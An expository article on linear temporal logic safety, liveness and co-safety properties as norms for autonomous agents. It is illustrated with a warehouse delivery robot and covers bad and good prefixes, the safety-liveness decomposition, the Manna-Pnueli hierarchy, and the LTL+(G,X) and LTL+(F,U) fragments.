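# Safety and Liveness Properties in Linear Temporal Logic as Norms for Autonomous Agents: Good and Bad Prefixes as Witnesses

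## Runs, temporal formulas and norms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating that something holds at the next step of a sequence, at every step from now on, at some later step, or until something else happens. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots act in a common environment, later used it to write norms, meaning standards of behaviour for the agents. One such norm, "never enter the people-only aisle", is a typical safety property, roughly a requirement that something bad never happens. The norm "deliver the parcel eventually" is a typical liveness property, roughly a requirement that something good happens at some point.

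Both norms cover the agent's whole future, which has no last step at which someone could check the result. An auditor with a log file, or a program that can block the agent's next move, must therefore judge the agent from a record of the steps so far. Some records, called bad prefixes, already prove a violation whatever the agent does next. Others, called good prefixes, prove compliance whatever it does next, and many records prove neither.

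The problem arises for current AI agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one language of temporal rules both to evaluate the recorded tool calls (requests to outside software) of language-model agents and to enforce the rules while an agent runs. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) writes the rules of a business process and the goals of its agents as LTL formulas.

### A warehouse robot as a transition system

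For example, a delivery robot might start in a loading bay. It can wait there, drive down a one-way ramp and through a pedestrian-only aisle, or use a service corridor. Both routes end at the delivery point, where the robot stays.

| State | Place | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | loading bay | none | s0 (wait), s1, s4 |
| s1 | ramp, upper part | none | s2 |
| s2 | ramp, lower part | none | s3 |
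| s3 | people-only aisle | aisle | s5 |
| s4 | service corridor | none | s5 |
| s5 | delivery point | delivered | s5 |

The layout combines two small examples from *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015). One is a system that can idle forever without reaching its goal. The other is a fork with a forbidden state three moves along one branch.

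The labels "aisle" and "delivered" are atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false at a given state. A transition system consists of a finite set of states S, a relation R that lists the possible moves between them, and a function V that assigns to each state the propositions true there. Alechina and colleagues require R to be serial, which means that every state has at least one successor. To meet this requirement, s5 has a move back to itself, so the final state repeats for ever once the robot's job is over.

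A run is an infinite path through the system, such as s0 s4 s5 s5 s5 and so on. A history is a finite beginning of a run, such as s0 s4. The system models only which moves the robot can make and does not determine which of them it will make.

Replacing each state on a run with its set of labels gives the run's trace. The trace of the run through the corridor has two empty entries, then "delivered", "delivered", and so on. The histories s0 s0 and s0 s1 both produce two empty entries, although in the first the robot is still in the loading bay and in the second it is already committed to the ramp. An observer who sees the states and has a map of the warehouse can therefore sometimes know more than one who sees only the labels.

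### The temporal operators

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") and a few temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a given step i of a given run, and the run satisfies the formula when the formula is true at step 0.

| Formula | True at step i when | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at step i+1 | p holds at the next step. |
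| G p | p is true at every step j ≥ i | p holds now and always afterwards. |
| F p | p is true at some step j ≥ i | p holds now or at some later step. |
| p U q | q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j | q holds sooner or later, and p holds until then. |
| p W q | p U q is true, or G p is true | p holds until q does, or for ever if q never does. |

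X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. F p is short for "true U p", since "true" places no condition on the steps before p holds. G p is short for ¬F¬p, since p always holds exactly when it never fails. The robot's prohibition G ¬aisle is therefore equivalent to ¬F aisle.

U and W (the "weak until") differ only when q never holds. For example, (¬aisle) U delivered and (¬aisle) W delivered are both true if the robot takes the corridor and both false if it takes the ramp, because it then reaches the aisle before the delivery point. If the robot waits in the loading bay forever, the W formula is true and the U formula is false. "Stay out of the aisle until you have delivered" can mean either in ordinary English, so someone who writes the rule in LTL has to decide whether the robot must ever deliver.

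Operators can also be nested. G(aisle → X delivered) means that whenever the robot is in the aisle, it is at the delivery point one step later. As a norm for this robot, the formula would forbid nothing, because every run of the warehouse satisfies it. State s3 leads only to s5, and runs that avoid s3 satisfy the formula trivially.

An LTL formula concerns one run at a time, so it cannot express that the robot could have taken the corridor when it took the ramp. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in a survey for the journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that a richer logic called CTL* adds operators for "on some continuation" and "on every continuation", which can express that an agent has a choice.

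### From a formula to a norm

In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) define a norm as a subset of the runs of a transition system. A run complies with the norm if it belongs to the subset and violates it otherwise. They leave open where the subset comes from. A legislator may have laid it down, it may have emerged from the agents' behaviour, or it may result from resolving a conflict between several norms. An LTL formula can specify the subset as all the runs that satisfy the formula. The 2015 paper adopts the same definition.

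Norms are attached to runs because marking some states as forbidden, though simpler, does not work for every norm. Marking s3 would be enough for G ¬aisle, but there is no state to mark for F delivered, since the robot is allowed to be in the loading bay and only staying there for ever is wrong. Even for G ¬aisle, the robot's current state does not always show whether it has complied. A robot at s5 has complied if it came through the corridor and has violated the norm if it came down the ramp.

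The same formula also makes sense without any particular warehouse. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a ban on taking drugs, which corresponds to the set of all infinite traces in which the proposition "drugs" is never true. In a given system, the formula selects the runs whose traces belong to this set. G ¬aisle rules out some runs of this robot, but every run would satisfy it in a warehouse without the ramp.

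Some norms, understood as sets of runs, cannot be expressed by any LTL formula, as Bulling and colleagues note. Suppose the warehouse owner wants the robot to wait an even number of steps before it leaves the loading bay. That rule divides the runs into compliant and violating ones, but no LTL formula over the labels "aisle" and "delivered" expresses it. Once the wait is longer than the number of X operators in a formula, one more step of waiting no longer changes whether the formula is true, so the formula cannot be true for every even wait and false for every odd one. The restriction to LTL matters little for the kinds of norm at issue here, but results about LTL norms cover only some sets of runs.

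Compliance in this sense is defined for complete infinite runs, so finite histories need a separate definition. For its guardrails, *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* defines a history as compliant when it is the beginning of at least one run consistent with a given set of strategies. This condition is weak because an agent may always be able to continue properly and still never do so.

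### Regimentation and sanctioning

A set of compliant runs does not specify how to handle violations. Designers of multi-agent systems have two main options: regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and sanctioning, which leaves them possible but penalises them.

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use chess to illustrate the difference between regimenting rules and reacting to violations. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, so a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. If the program instead allows illegal moves and an automatic referee reacts to each one, the rules are the same but the players have more options. A player might make an illegal move to distract the opponent or to signal something. They remark that for an agent under regimentation, the norm "is just a fact", because the agent cannot choose whether to obey it.

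Regimentation makes some paths of a transition system inaccessible (*Reasoning about Norms Revision*, 2018). *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) describes a method from earlier work that redirects each forbidden move back to the state where it started, so that the agent always has an action available. If the warehouse owner redirects the move from s0 to s1, a robot that tries to enter the ramp waits another step instead. If the owner redirects the move from s2 to s3 instead, the robot still never enters the aisle, but once on the ramp it stays there forever and never delivers. A sanctioning norm in the same framework leaves the moves unchanged. It consists of a condition on states, a set of actions and a set of penalties, and an agent incurs the penalties if it performs one of the actions in a state where the condition holds.

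Regimentation has drawbacks, even though it looks like the safer option. Alechina, Dastani and Logan stress in their 2018 survey that it reduces the agents' autonomy. Grossi and colleagues add that it can slow ordinary business. They imagine a postal service that hands over a parcel only after the addressee has opened it and confirmed that nothing is broken, which would prevent damaged deliveries but make every delivery slow. Some norms cannot be regimented at all. The example Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* is the duty to return library books within two weeks, presumably because the library can refuse a loan but cannot force the borrower to bring the book back.

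Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers AI agents that control heating and other equipment in buildings. A checking program can refuse to execute a command that would break a temperature limit, but the temperature can still cross the limit, either because of a disturbance missing from the program's model of the building or because the temperature drifts while no other command replaces the refused one. A transition system does not represent this difference between blocking a command and preventing a violation, since in the model a blocked move does not happen.

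Sanctioning requires that someone be able to observe the violation. Speeding fines, for example, require people to measure speeds and issue the fines, and those people are under norms too. Grossi and colleagues point out that this could go on without end, with a committee to check the referee and another body to check the committee, unless at some level the designers regiment the norms or let violations pass. They consider one level of checking sufficient for electronic institutions, assuming that the designer programs the referee and can rely on it.

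The meaning of "enforcement" varies in this literature. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* uses it for checks and penalties, as opposed to regimentation. Alechina and colleagues use it for regimentation at run time by a guard, a function that determines after each history which next states remain open to the agent. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout define a norm in the same way as Alechina and colleagues but had sanctions in mind. Both regimentation and sanctions depend on finite histories, because a guard has to decide before the agent moves and a fine has to fall due at a definite step.

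### Three kinds of run, two norms

The warehouse has infinitely many runs, of three kinds. The robot can wait in the loading bay forever. It can wait there for n ≥ 0 steps and then take the corridor, reaching the delivery point after n+2 moves. Or it can wait n steps and then take the ramp, reaching the aisle after n+3 moves and the delivery point one move later.

| Run | G ¬aisle | F delivered |
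|---|---|---|
| waits for ever | complies | violates |
| waits n steps, then corridor | complies | complies |
| waits n steps, then ramp | violates | complies |

Each norm alone allows runs that its author would probably not want. A robot that never leaves the loading bay obeys the prohibition G ¬aisle, and a robot that drives through the people in the aisle to make its delivery fulfils the duty F delivered. Only the corridor runs satisfy the conjunction G ¬aisle ∧ F delivered.

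The table classifies complete runs, but an observer only ever sees a finite part of one. Suppose the robot has waited for a thousand steps. Its history so far could begin a run of any of the three kinds, including the one in which it never moves. Which of the table's six verdicts could an observer reach after finitely many steps?

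## Safety, liveness and the prefixes that prove them

An observer who sees only the labels could reach three of the six verdicts. Once the robot is in the aisle, it has violated G ¬aisle, whatever it does afterwards, and reaching the delivery point fulfils F delivered, whichever route it took. The other three verdicts concern runs on which something never happens, and no finite record can show that. An observer who also knows that the robot never leaves the delivery point could reach a fourth, but only because of this warehouse's layout.

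### Lamport's two kinds of property

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from work on concurrent programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, described a safety property as one stating that "something will not happen" and a liveness property as one stating that "something must happen". The usual slogans, "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens", came later and added the value judgement. Lamport's leading example is a buffer that holds at most b messages. Its safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. Program termination is a liveness property.

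Lamport distinguished safety from liveness because they need different proofs. If the warehouse owner closes the ramp, we can prove G ¬aisle by checking that the robot starts in the loading bay and that no move leads from the loading bay, the corridor or the delivery point to anywhere else. A proof of F delivered needs a quantity that shrinks with every move, such as the number of moves left. No such proof can work in this warehouse, because the robot can wait in the loading bay without getting closer to delivery. Lamport's programs had a similar problem, since an execution might run one process at every step and never run the other. He had to exclude such executions to prove liveness, but not to prove safety.

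Like the robot that never leaves the loading bay, a program can obey a prohibition and still be useless. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give the example of two processes that must never simultaneously be in their critical sections (the parts of their code that use a shared resource). A program in which neither process ever enters its critical section meets this requirement.

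The slogans are good enough for examples like these but too loose to classify p U q. Each fits part of the norm (¬aisle) U delivered, which forbids something bad, entering the aisle before the delivery, and requires something good, the delivery itself. The classification can also change with the wording. If we call it bad that the robot never delivers, then F delivered also fits the safety slogan that something bad does not happen.

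Specialists apply the slogan "something good will eventually happen" to different classes of properties. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, use it for co-safety properties, whose fulfilment can always be detected in finite time. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, remark that co-safety could be an alternative formalisation of Lamport's informal idea of liveness. The choice matters because p U q is a co-safety property but not a liveness property in the standard sense, while G F p ("p holds infinitely often") is a liveness property but not a co-safety property.

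### Definitions

In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that precise definitions came only later, his own for safety in 1984 and one for liveness in 1985. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives that definition of liveness and a slightly more general definition of safety. The terms "bad prefix" and "good prefix" follow *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010).

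A property P is a set of infinite traces. We write xy for a finite prefix x followed by an infinite trace y.

- x is a bad prefix of P if xy is outside P for every y.
- x is a good prefix of P if xy is in P for every y.
- P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a co-safety property if every trace in P begins with a good prefix.
- P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefix, so that for every x there is some y with xy in P.

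Here y ranges over all infinite traces, including ones the robot could never produce in its warehouse. Two empty entries are therefore not a bad prefix of G ¬aisle, even if the robot is already on the ramp. If the robot waits n steps and then takes the ramp, the shortest bad prefix has n+4 entries: n+1 from the loading bay, one from each of the two parts of the ramp, and a final "aisle". Every longer record of the same run is also bad, so the observer can stop watching then.

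The bad thing may be visible only across several entries. Under the nested formula G(aisle → X delivered), for example, a record that ends with the robot in the aisle is not yet bad, but it becomes bad if delivered is false in the next entry. Lamport's 1984 definition did not cover such norms, because he assumed that repeating a state never changes whether a property holds, and repeating the aisle entry does change whether this norm holds. Alpern and Schneider dropped the assumption, arguing that "the value of x differs in any two successive states" ought to count as a safety property.

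Alpern and Schneider's definition also rules out the rewording trick, because it requires a bad thing to be irremediable and to happen at an identifiable point. Never delivering does not count as a bad thing, because it happens at no particular step. They place no such restriction on good things, so under G F delivered, for instance, the good thing can be an infinite series of deliveries that is never complete.

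Negation exchanges the two kinds of prefix. Every continuation of x violates a formula φ exactly when every continuation of x satisfies ¬φ. The bad prefixes of φ are therefore the good prefixes of ¬φ, so φ is a safety property exactly when ¬φ is a co-safety property. For example, a record that contains an aisle entry refutes G ¬aisle and proves its negation, F aisle.

The negation of a liveness property has no good prefixes, but it may or may not have bad ones. For example, F p is a liveness property, and its negation G ¬p is a safety property. G F p is also a liveness property, but so is its negation F G ¬p ("from some step on, p never holds"), because any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy either formula.

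### Is "no bad prefix" the right definition of liveness?

Alpern and Schneider argue that this definition of liveness is the most permissive one possible, though it may seem an odd rendering of "something good eventually happens" because it mentions no good thing. If a proposed liveness property P had a bad prefix x, then P would forbid x as something bad that cannot be remedied, so P would be at least partly a safety property.

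Alpern and Schneider considered two stricter definitions of liveness. Absolute liveness, which they credit to A. P. Sistla, requires that adding any finite beginning to a trace in P gives another trace in P. This excludes G(request → F delivered), the duty to deliver after every request. A trace without requests or deliveries fulfils the duty, but the same trace placed after one unanswered request violates it. Since the duty to answer requests is a standard example of liveness, the definition looks too narrow. Uniform liveness requires a single continuation that satisfies the property after every finite beginning. It excludes the property "if A holds at the start, B eventually holds for ever, and otherwise B eventually stops holding for ever", because the continuation needed depends on how the trace began. Alpern and Schneider think that this property, too, requires something good to happen.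 They concede that nobody can prove such a definition correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

They report in a footnote a different complaint from the logician Gordon Plotkin, that the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. The norms F G delivered ("end up at the delivery point for good") and F G ¬delivered ("end up away from it for good") are both liveness properties. No trace satisfies both, so every finite prefix, even the empty one, is a bad prefix of their conjunction. This is awkward for an algebra of properties, but it seems right for norms. An agent may be able to fulfil either of two duties but not both, and here one can see that before the agent has done anything.

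### Which formulas belong where

In the following table, p and q are different atomic propositions. A formula can belong to more than one of the classes safety, co-safety and liveness, and the table lists all that apply.

| Formula | Classes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G p | safety | A beginning with a step at which p fails is bad. No beginning is good, because p can always fail at the next step. |
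| F p | liveness, co-safety | No beginning is bad, because p can still come. Once p has held, the beginning is good. |
| p U q | co-safety | A beginning in which q has come, with p at every step before it, is good. A first step with neither p nor q is a bad prefix, so the formula is not liveness. If p holds for ever and q never does, the trace violates the formula without a bad prefix, so it is not safety either. |
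| p W q | safety | The bad prefixes are those of p U q. If p holds for ever and q never does, the trace now satisfies the formula, but without a good prefix. |
| X p | safety, co-safety | The first two steps always decide the matter. |
| G F p | liveness | After any beginning, p can hold at every further step or at none. There are neither bad nor good prefixes. |
| G(p → F q) | liveness | After any beginning, q can hold for ever, which satisfies the formula, or p can hold for ever without q, which violates it. There are neither bad nor good prefixes. |
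| true | safety, liveness, co-safety | No trace violates it, and the empty beginning is already good. |

"True" is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, but a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no trace can violate a property that is both. A norm that forbids at least one trace therefore can't be in both classes. Co-safety, however, overlaps with each of the other two classes.

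The entry for p U q is the most likely to cause confusion in work on norms. Alechina and colleagues (2015) call the formulas of the fragment LTL+(F,U), including p U q, liveness norms, although a wrong first step can permanently violate p U q.

Every violation of a safety norm has a finite proof, but compliance may not. G ¬aisle has no good prefixes, so a clean log of a million steps shows an auditor only that the robot has not violated the norm yet. For some safety norms, a finite log can prove compliance on some runs. Once the robot has delivered without entering the aisle, (¬aisle) W delivered holds whatever happens later. If the robot waits in the loading bay for ever, it also complies, but no finite log proves it.

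A co-safety norm reverses the auditor's position. Every compliant robot eventually has a record that proves its compliance, but a violation may never be proved. If the norm is also a liveness norm, no finite record can prove a violation. Under F delivered, for example, a robot that has not delivered after a thousand steps may still do so. For G(request → F delivered), the auditor can never prove compliance or violation from a finite record, although every complete run either complies or does not.

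Many norms people would want belong to none of the three classes. The warehouse owner's full requirement, G ¬aisle ∧ F delivered, has bad prefixes, so it is not a liveness property. A robot that waits for ever violates it, but its run has no bad prefix, so the requirement is not a safety property. It is not a co-safety property either, since even after a proper delivery the labels do not rule out the robot entering the aisle later.

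### Splitting a norm into a safety part and a liveness part

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but Manna and Pnueli's version needs only prefixes.

The closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. Every finite prefix of such a trace can still be extended to a trace in P. The safety part of P is cl(P), and the liveness part is L, the set of traces that are in P or outside cl(P). The proof has four steps.

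1. P is contained in cl(P). If a trace is in P, each of its beginnings has at least one continuation in P, namely the rest of that same trace.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) begins with some bad prefix x of P. Every other trace that begins with x is outside cl(P) for the same reason, so x is also a bad prefix of cl(P).
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning x. If x has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, x is a bad prefix of P, so all its continuations are outside cl(P) and hence in L. Either way, x is not a bad prefix of L.
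4. The intersection of cl(P) and L is P. A trace in L is in P or outside cl(P), and the intersection leaves out those outside cl(P). By step 1 it keeps all of P.

For example, a trace has no bad prefix for p U q as long as p holds at every step before q comes, even if q never comes, so the closure is p W q. The only traces in the closure that violate p U q are those on which p always holds and q never does. L contains every other trace, so L is F q ∨ F ¬p.

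The usual way to split the formula is p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q, which has a different liveness part, F q. This split is also correct, because a trace that satisfies p W q fails p U q only if q never holds. A property can therefore have more than one liveness part. The recipe always produces the largest, because L leaves out only the traces that any liveness part has to leave out.

For norms, the smaller liveness property is often better. For (¬aisle) U delivered, the recipe gives the duty F delivered ∨ F aisle, which a robot can fulfil by driving into the people-only aisle. This does no harm when the duty is combined with the prohibition (¬aisle) W delivered, which already rules out such runs. But an owner who wanted separate penalties for violating the prohibition and the duty would do better with F delivered, which states what the robot is supposed to achieve.

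Alpern and Schneider also show that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, the prohibition G ¬aisle is equivalent to the conjunction of G ¬aisle ∨ F G delivered and G ¬aisle ∨ F G ¬delivered. Any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy the first formula by making delivered true from some point on, or the second by making it false from some point on, but no trace can do both. An auditor who checked the two formulas separately would therefore never find a violation, while one who checked their conjunction would find it at the first step in the aisle. Splitting a norm into parts can thus remove the finite evidence of violations, even when the conjunction of the parts is equivalent to the original norm. The split into cl(P) and L avoids this, because cl(P) keeps every bad prefix of P.

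In topological terms, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. A set is closed if it contains every trace whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of traces in the set. A set is dense if every finite prefix of every trace is also a prefix of some trace in the set. F delivered, for example, is not closed, because it excludes the trace in which delivery never happens, even though every finite prefix of that trace can be extended to one in which delivery happens later.

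### Computing the split

If a finite machine can recognise a property, the property's safety and liveness parts can be found mechanically. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) shows how to do this with Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, reads an infinite trace one entry at a time, and accepts the trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Translation procedures turn any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton.

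An automaton for p U q needs two states. It stays in the start state, which is not accepting, while it reads entries with p but not q. When it reads an entry with q, it moves to an accepting state and stays there permanently. The start state has no move for an entry with neither p nor q, so the automaton rejects the trace.

The automaton can thus reject a trace by getting stuck, which corresponds to a bad thing having happened, or by never settling in the accepting state, which corresponds to a good thing never happening. Alpern and Schneider obtain the safety part by first deleting every state from which no accepting state is reachable and then making all remaining states accepting, so that the automaton can reject only by getting stuck. In the example it now also accepts the traces on which p holds for ever, and the result is p W q, as before. For the liveness part of a deterministic automaton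 (one with at most one move for each entry), they keep the original accepting states and add another that accepts all the traces on which the automaton would have got stuck. In the example this gives F q ∨ F ¬p.

The construction also gives a test for each class. The original property is a safety property exactly when the automaton accepts the same traces after every state is made accepting, and a liveness property exactly when the automaton then accepts all traces.

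Kupferman and Vardi describe deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula as PSPACE-complete. The problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Someone who writes norms might therefore prefer a form that makes the class obvious. One such form uses formulas α that look only at the steps up to the present one. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) recall from earlier work, in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, that an LTL property is a safety property exactly when it is equivalent to some G α, and a co-safety property exactly when it is equivalent to some F α. For example, the norm (¬aisle) W delivered amounts to "always, if the robot is in the aisle, it has already delivered".

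### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Liveness is broad enough to include both F delivered, which one delivery proves, and G F delivered, which no finite record can prove or refute. Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification. They take a test α that any finite record passes or fails, and classify properties by how often the growing record of a run must pass it.

| Class | The record must pass the test | Form | Example |
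|---|---|---|---|
| safety | at every step | G α | G p, p W q |
| guarantee | at least once | F α | F p, p U q |
| recurrence | infinitely often | G F α | G F p, G(p → F q) |
| persistence | at every step from some point on | F G α | F G p |

Guarantee is another name for co-safety. The formula G(p → F q) is in the recurrence class because it holds exactly when, infinitely often, every request p so far has been answered by q. Negation exchanges safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence.

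The recurrence and persistence classes each contain all safety and guarantee properties. For example, the prohibition G ¬aisle is also a recurrence property, because a robot whose record infinitely often passes the test "the robot has never been in the aisle so far" passes it at every step. Manna and Pnueli add two larger classes. Combinations of safety and guarantee properties by "and", "or" and "not" form the obligation class, which includes the owner's norm G ¬aisle ∧ F delivered. The name does not refer to moral or legal obligation. Combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the reactivity class, which covers everything that LTL can express.

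Manna and Pnueli call this hierarchy in some sense "orthogonal" to the division into safety and liveness. F p and p U q are both guarantee properties, but only F p is a liveness property. The decomposition theorem connects the two classifications. If a property belongs to any class of the hierarchy other than safety, one can choose its liveness part from the same class. For example, the liveness part of p U q can be the guarantee property F q.

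The documentation of Spot, a software tool for temporal logic, gives some evidence of how common the classes are. In it, *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* sorts 55 LTL patterns, collected by Dwyer and colleagues in 1998, into the smallest class that contains each. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 recurrence, two obligation, two reactivity, one guarantee and one persistence, so for two thirds of the patterns every violation has a finite proof. The count does not measure how often people use each pattern, and the collection was not made for agents' norms, where duties to achieve something may well be more common.

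The hierarchy is most useful for distinguishing duties that sound alike. "The robot must respond to requests with deliveries" could mean any of the following, all adapted from a list in Manna and Pnueli.

| Formula | Meaning | Smallest class | Can a finite record prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| request → F delivered | If there is a request at the first step, a delivery comes at some point. | guarantee | yes, on every compliant run |
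| F request → F(request ∧ F delivered) | If there is ever a request, at least one delivery follows. | obligation | yes, but not if no request ever comes |
| G(request → F delivered) | A delivery follows every request. | recurrence | no |
| G(request → F G delivered) | After any request, the robot eventually stays at the delivery point for good. | persistence | no |
| G F request → G F delivered | If requests keep coming for ever, so do deliveries. | reactivity | no |

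All five are liveness properties, so a robot that has ignored every request so far has not provably violated any of them. They differ in what they permit in the long run. Under the last formula, the robot may ignore any finite number of requests, provided it does not stop delivering while requests keep coming. Manna and Pnueli warn against building a system to exploit this. Such a system would need to know whether the requests will go on forever, which it can never find out, so a reasonable implementation has to try to answer every one.

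## The fragments LTL+(G,X) and LTL+(F,U)

Finding the class of a formula like these five requires reasoning about prefixes or running an automaton test that can take a lot of computation. Alechina and colleagues instead classified norms by the operators in their formulas. They write LTL+(T1, T2, …) for the LTL formulas that use only the temporal operators in the brackets, with none of them inside a negation. In Definition 16 of their 2015 paper, they call a formula a safety norm if it belongs to LTL+(G,X) and a "(finite) liveness norm" if it belongs to LTL+(F,U). Their example of a safety norm is G(p → X q), and their examples of liveness norms are F p and p U q.

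Taken literally, the definition excludes the paper's own safety example. The paper's grammar has only ¬ and ∧ as basic connectives, so p → X q would be short for ¬(p ∧ ¬X q), which puts X inside two negations. Presumably ∨ is meant to be basic too, so that p → X q is short for ¬p ∨ X q. On this reading, every formula of LTL+(G,X) is built from conditions on a single step, such as "aisle" or ¬aisle, using ∧, ∨, X and G. The formulas of LTL+(F,U) use F and U in place of X and G. F is redundant there, since F p is short for "true U p".

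A formula can also fail the test only because of how it is written. "If the robot ever enters the aisle, its alarm is on at the start" is F aisle → alarm. The F is on the left of an implication and therefore inside a negation, but the formula is equivalent to G ¬aisle ∨ alarm, which belongs to LTL+(G,X). So it makes sense to move all negations inward before applying the test, replacing ¬F p with G ¬p, ¬G p with F ¬p, and ¬X p with X ¬p. The replacement for ¬X p is correct on infinite traces, where *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses it to identify safety and co-safety formulas. It fails at the last step of a finite trace, which has no next step.

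### Why these operators guarantee finite evidence

Alechina and colleagues note that every run that violates a norm in LTL+(G,X) has a bad prefix, and that every run that satisfies a norm in LTL+(F,U) has a good prefix. They state this for the runs of a given transition system and refer to a textbook for the general discussion. The result holds for all infinite traces, and one can prove it by induction on the structure of the formula. The proof uses the fact that a bad prefix stays bad when it is extended, and likewise for a good prefix.

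Suppose that a trace violates a formula of LTL+(G,X).

- If the formula is a condition on a single step, the first entry alone is a bad prefix.
- If it is φ ∧ ψ, the trace violates φ or ψ. A bad prefix of either one is also a bad prefix of the conjunction.
- If it is φ ∨ ψ, the trace violates both and begins with a bad prefix of each. The longer of the two prefixes is bad for both formulas, and so for the disjunction.
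- If it is X φ, the trace without its first entry violates φ and begins with a bad prefix of φ. Putting the first entry back gives a bad prefix of X φ.
- If it is G φ, then φ fails at some step i. The trace from step i onwards begins with a bad prefix of φ, and adding the entries before step i gives a bad prefix of G φ.

Now suppose that a trace satisfies a formula of LTL+(F,U).

- If the formula is a condition on a single step, the first entry is a good prefix.
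- If it is φ ∨ ψ, a good prefix of whichever formula the trace satisfies is enough. If it is φ ∧ ψ, the trace begins with a good prefix of each, and the longer one is good for both.
- If it is F φ, then φ holds at some step i, and the entries up to the end of a good prefix that starts there form a good prefix of F φ.
- If it is φ U ψ, then ψ holds at some step j and φ holds at each of the j steps before it. Each of these j+1 facts has a good prefix that ends after finitely many steps. The beginning of the trace that reaches the latest of these ends is a good prefix of φ U ψ.

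Both proofs work because finitely many pieces of evidence suffice for each operator. Adding F to LTL+(G,X) would break the proof for safety. A trace violates F φ only if φ fails at every step, so the evidence includes a separate piece for each of infinitely many steps, and no finite prefix contains them all.

The induction also shows how late the evidence can arrive. In G ψ, where X is the only temporal operator in ψ and is nested at most d deep, a failure of ψ at step i is provable by step i+d. For G(p → X q), that means one step after p. Nesting one G inside another removes this limit. Suppose the robot must keep its warning light on until the warehouse has closed for good, written as G(light ∨ G closed). The robot turns the light off at step 10, while the warehouse is closed, but the warehouse reopens at step 5,000. Only then can the observer prove a violation, even though the robot did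 nothing wrong at that step.

### Operators inside a negation

The formula F ¬F p shows why the fragments exclude temporal operators inside negations. Its only temporal operator is F, so it would belong to LTL+(F,U) without this restriction. But it is equivalent to F G ¬p, which has neither good nor bad prefixes.

The negation has turned the inner F into a G, and a finite prefix may not be enough to guarantee that a G holds. Even the shorter formula ¬F p, which is equivalent to G ¬p, has no good prefixes, although it has bad ones. Negation causes the same problem for safety norms. G is the only temporal operator in G ¬G p, but the formula is equivalent to G F ¬p and has no bad prefixes. An X inside a negation doesn't cause this problem, because it remains an X when the negation is moved inward.

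### Is a "finite liveness norm" a liveness property?

"Liveness" is a poor name for the class LTL+(F,U). The fragment contains p U q, which is not a liveness property, and p ∧ ¬p, which would count as a liveness norm although no run can satisfy it. Its formulas are all co-safety, meaning that every run that satisfies one has a good prefix. The fragment therefore cannot express G F p, a liveness property that has no good prefixes.

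Alechina and colleagues also use "liveness" in its standard sense. When they explain why guards cannot perfectly enforce F p, they refer to "the non-existence of finite bad prefixes for liveness properties". That is true of F p but not of every formula they call a liveness norm. For example, a single step at which p and q are both false, before q has held, proves a violation of p U q. A reader who applies the remark to the whole fragment might wrongly conclude that an auditor can never catch such a violation.

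Many formulas of the fragment are nevertheless liveness properties in both senses. If some trace satisfies φ, then F φ is a liveness property, because any finite prefix can be followed by that trace. For example, F(loaded ∧ F delivered), the duty to be loaded at some point and deliver then or later, is a liveness property. The formula loaded ∧ F delivered is not, because a robot that starts without a load has already violated it.

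A bare proposition belongs to both fragments because it contains no temporal operators. "The robot starts with its alarm on" is therefore both a safety norm and a liveness norm under Definition 16, although only "true" is both a safety and a liveness property in the standard sense. The norms that both fragments can express are exactly the conditions on the first step. If both fragments can express a norm, every trace has a good or a bad prefix for it. Since only finitely many sets of labels are possible at each step, there is some n such that the first n entries of any trace determine whether the norm holds. Formulas of LTL+(F,U) do not contain X, so repeating an entry of a trace never changes whether they are true. We can therefore repeat the first entry of any trace until there are n copies at the front without changing whether the norm holds. Those n copies determine whether it holds,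 so the norm depends only on the first entry.

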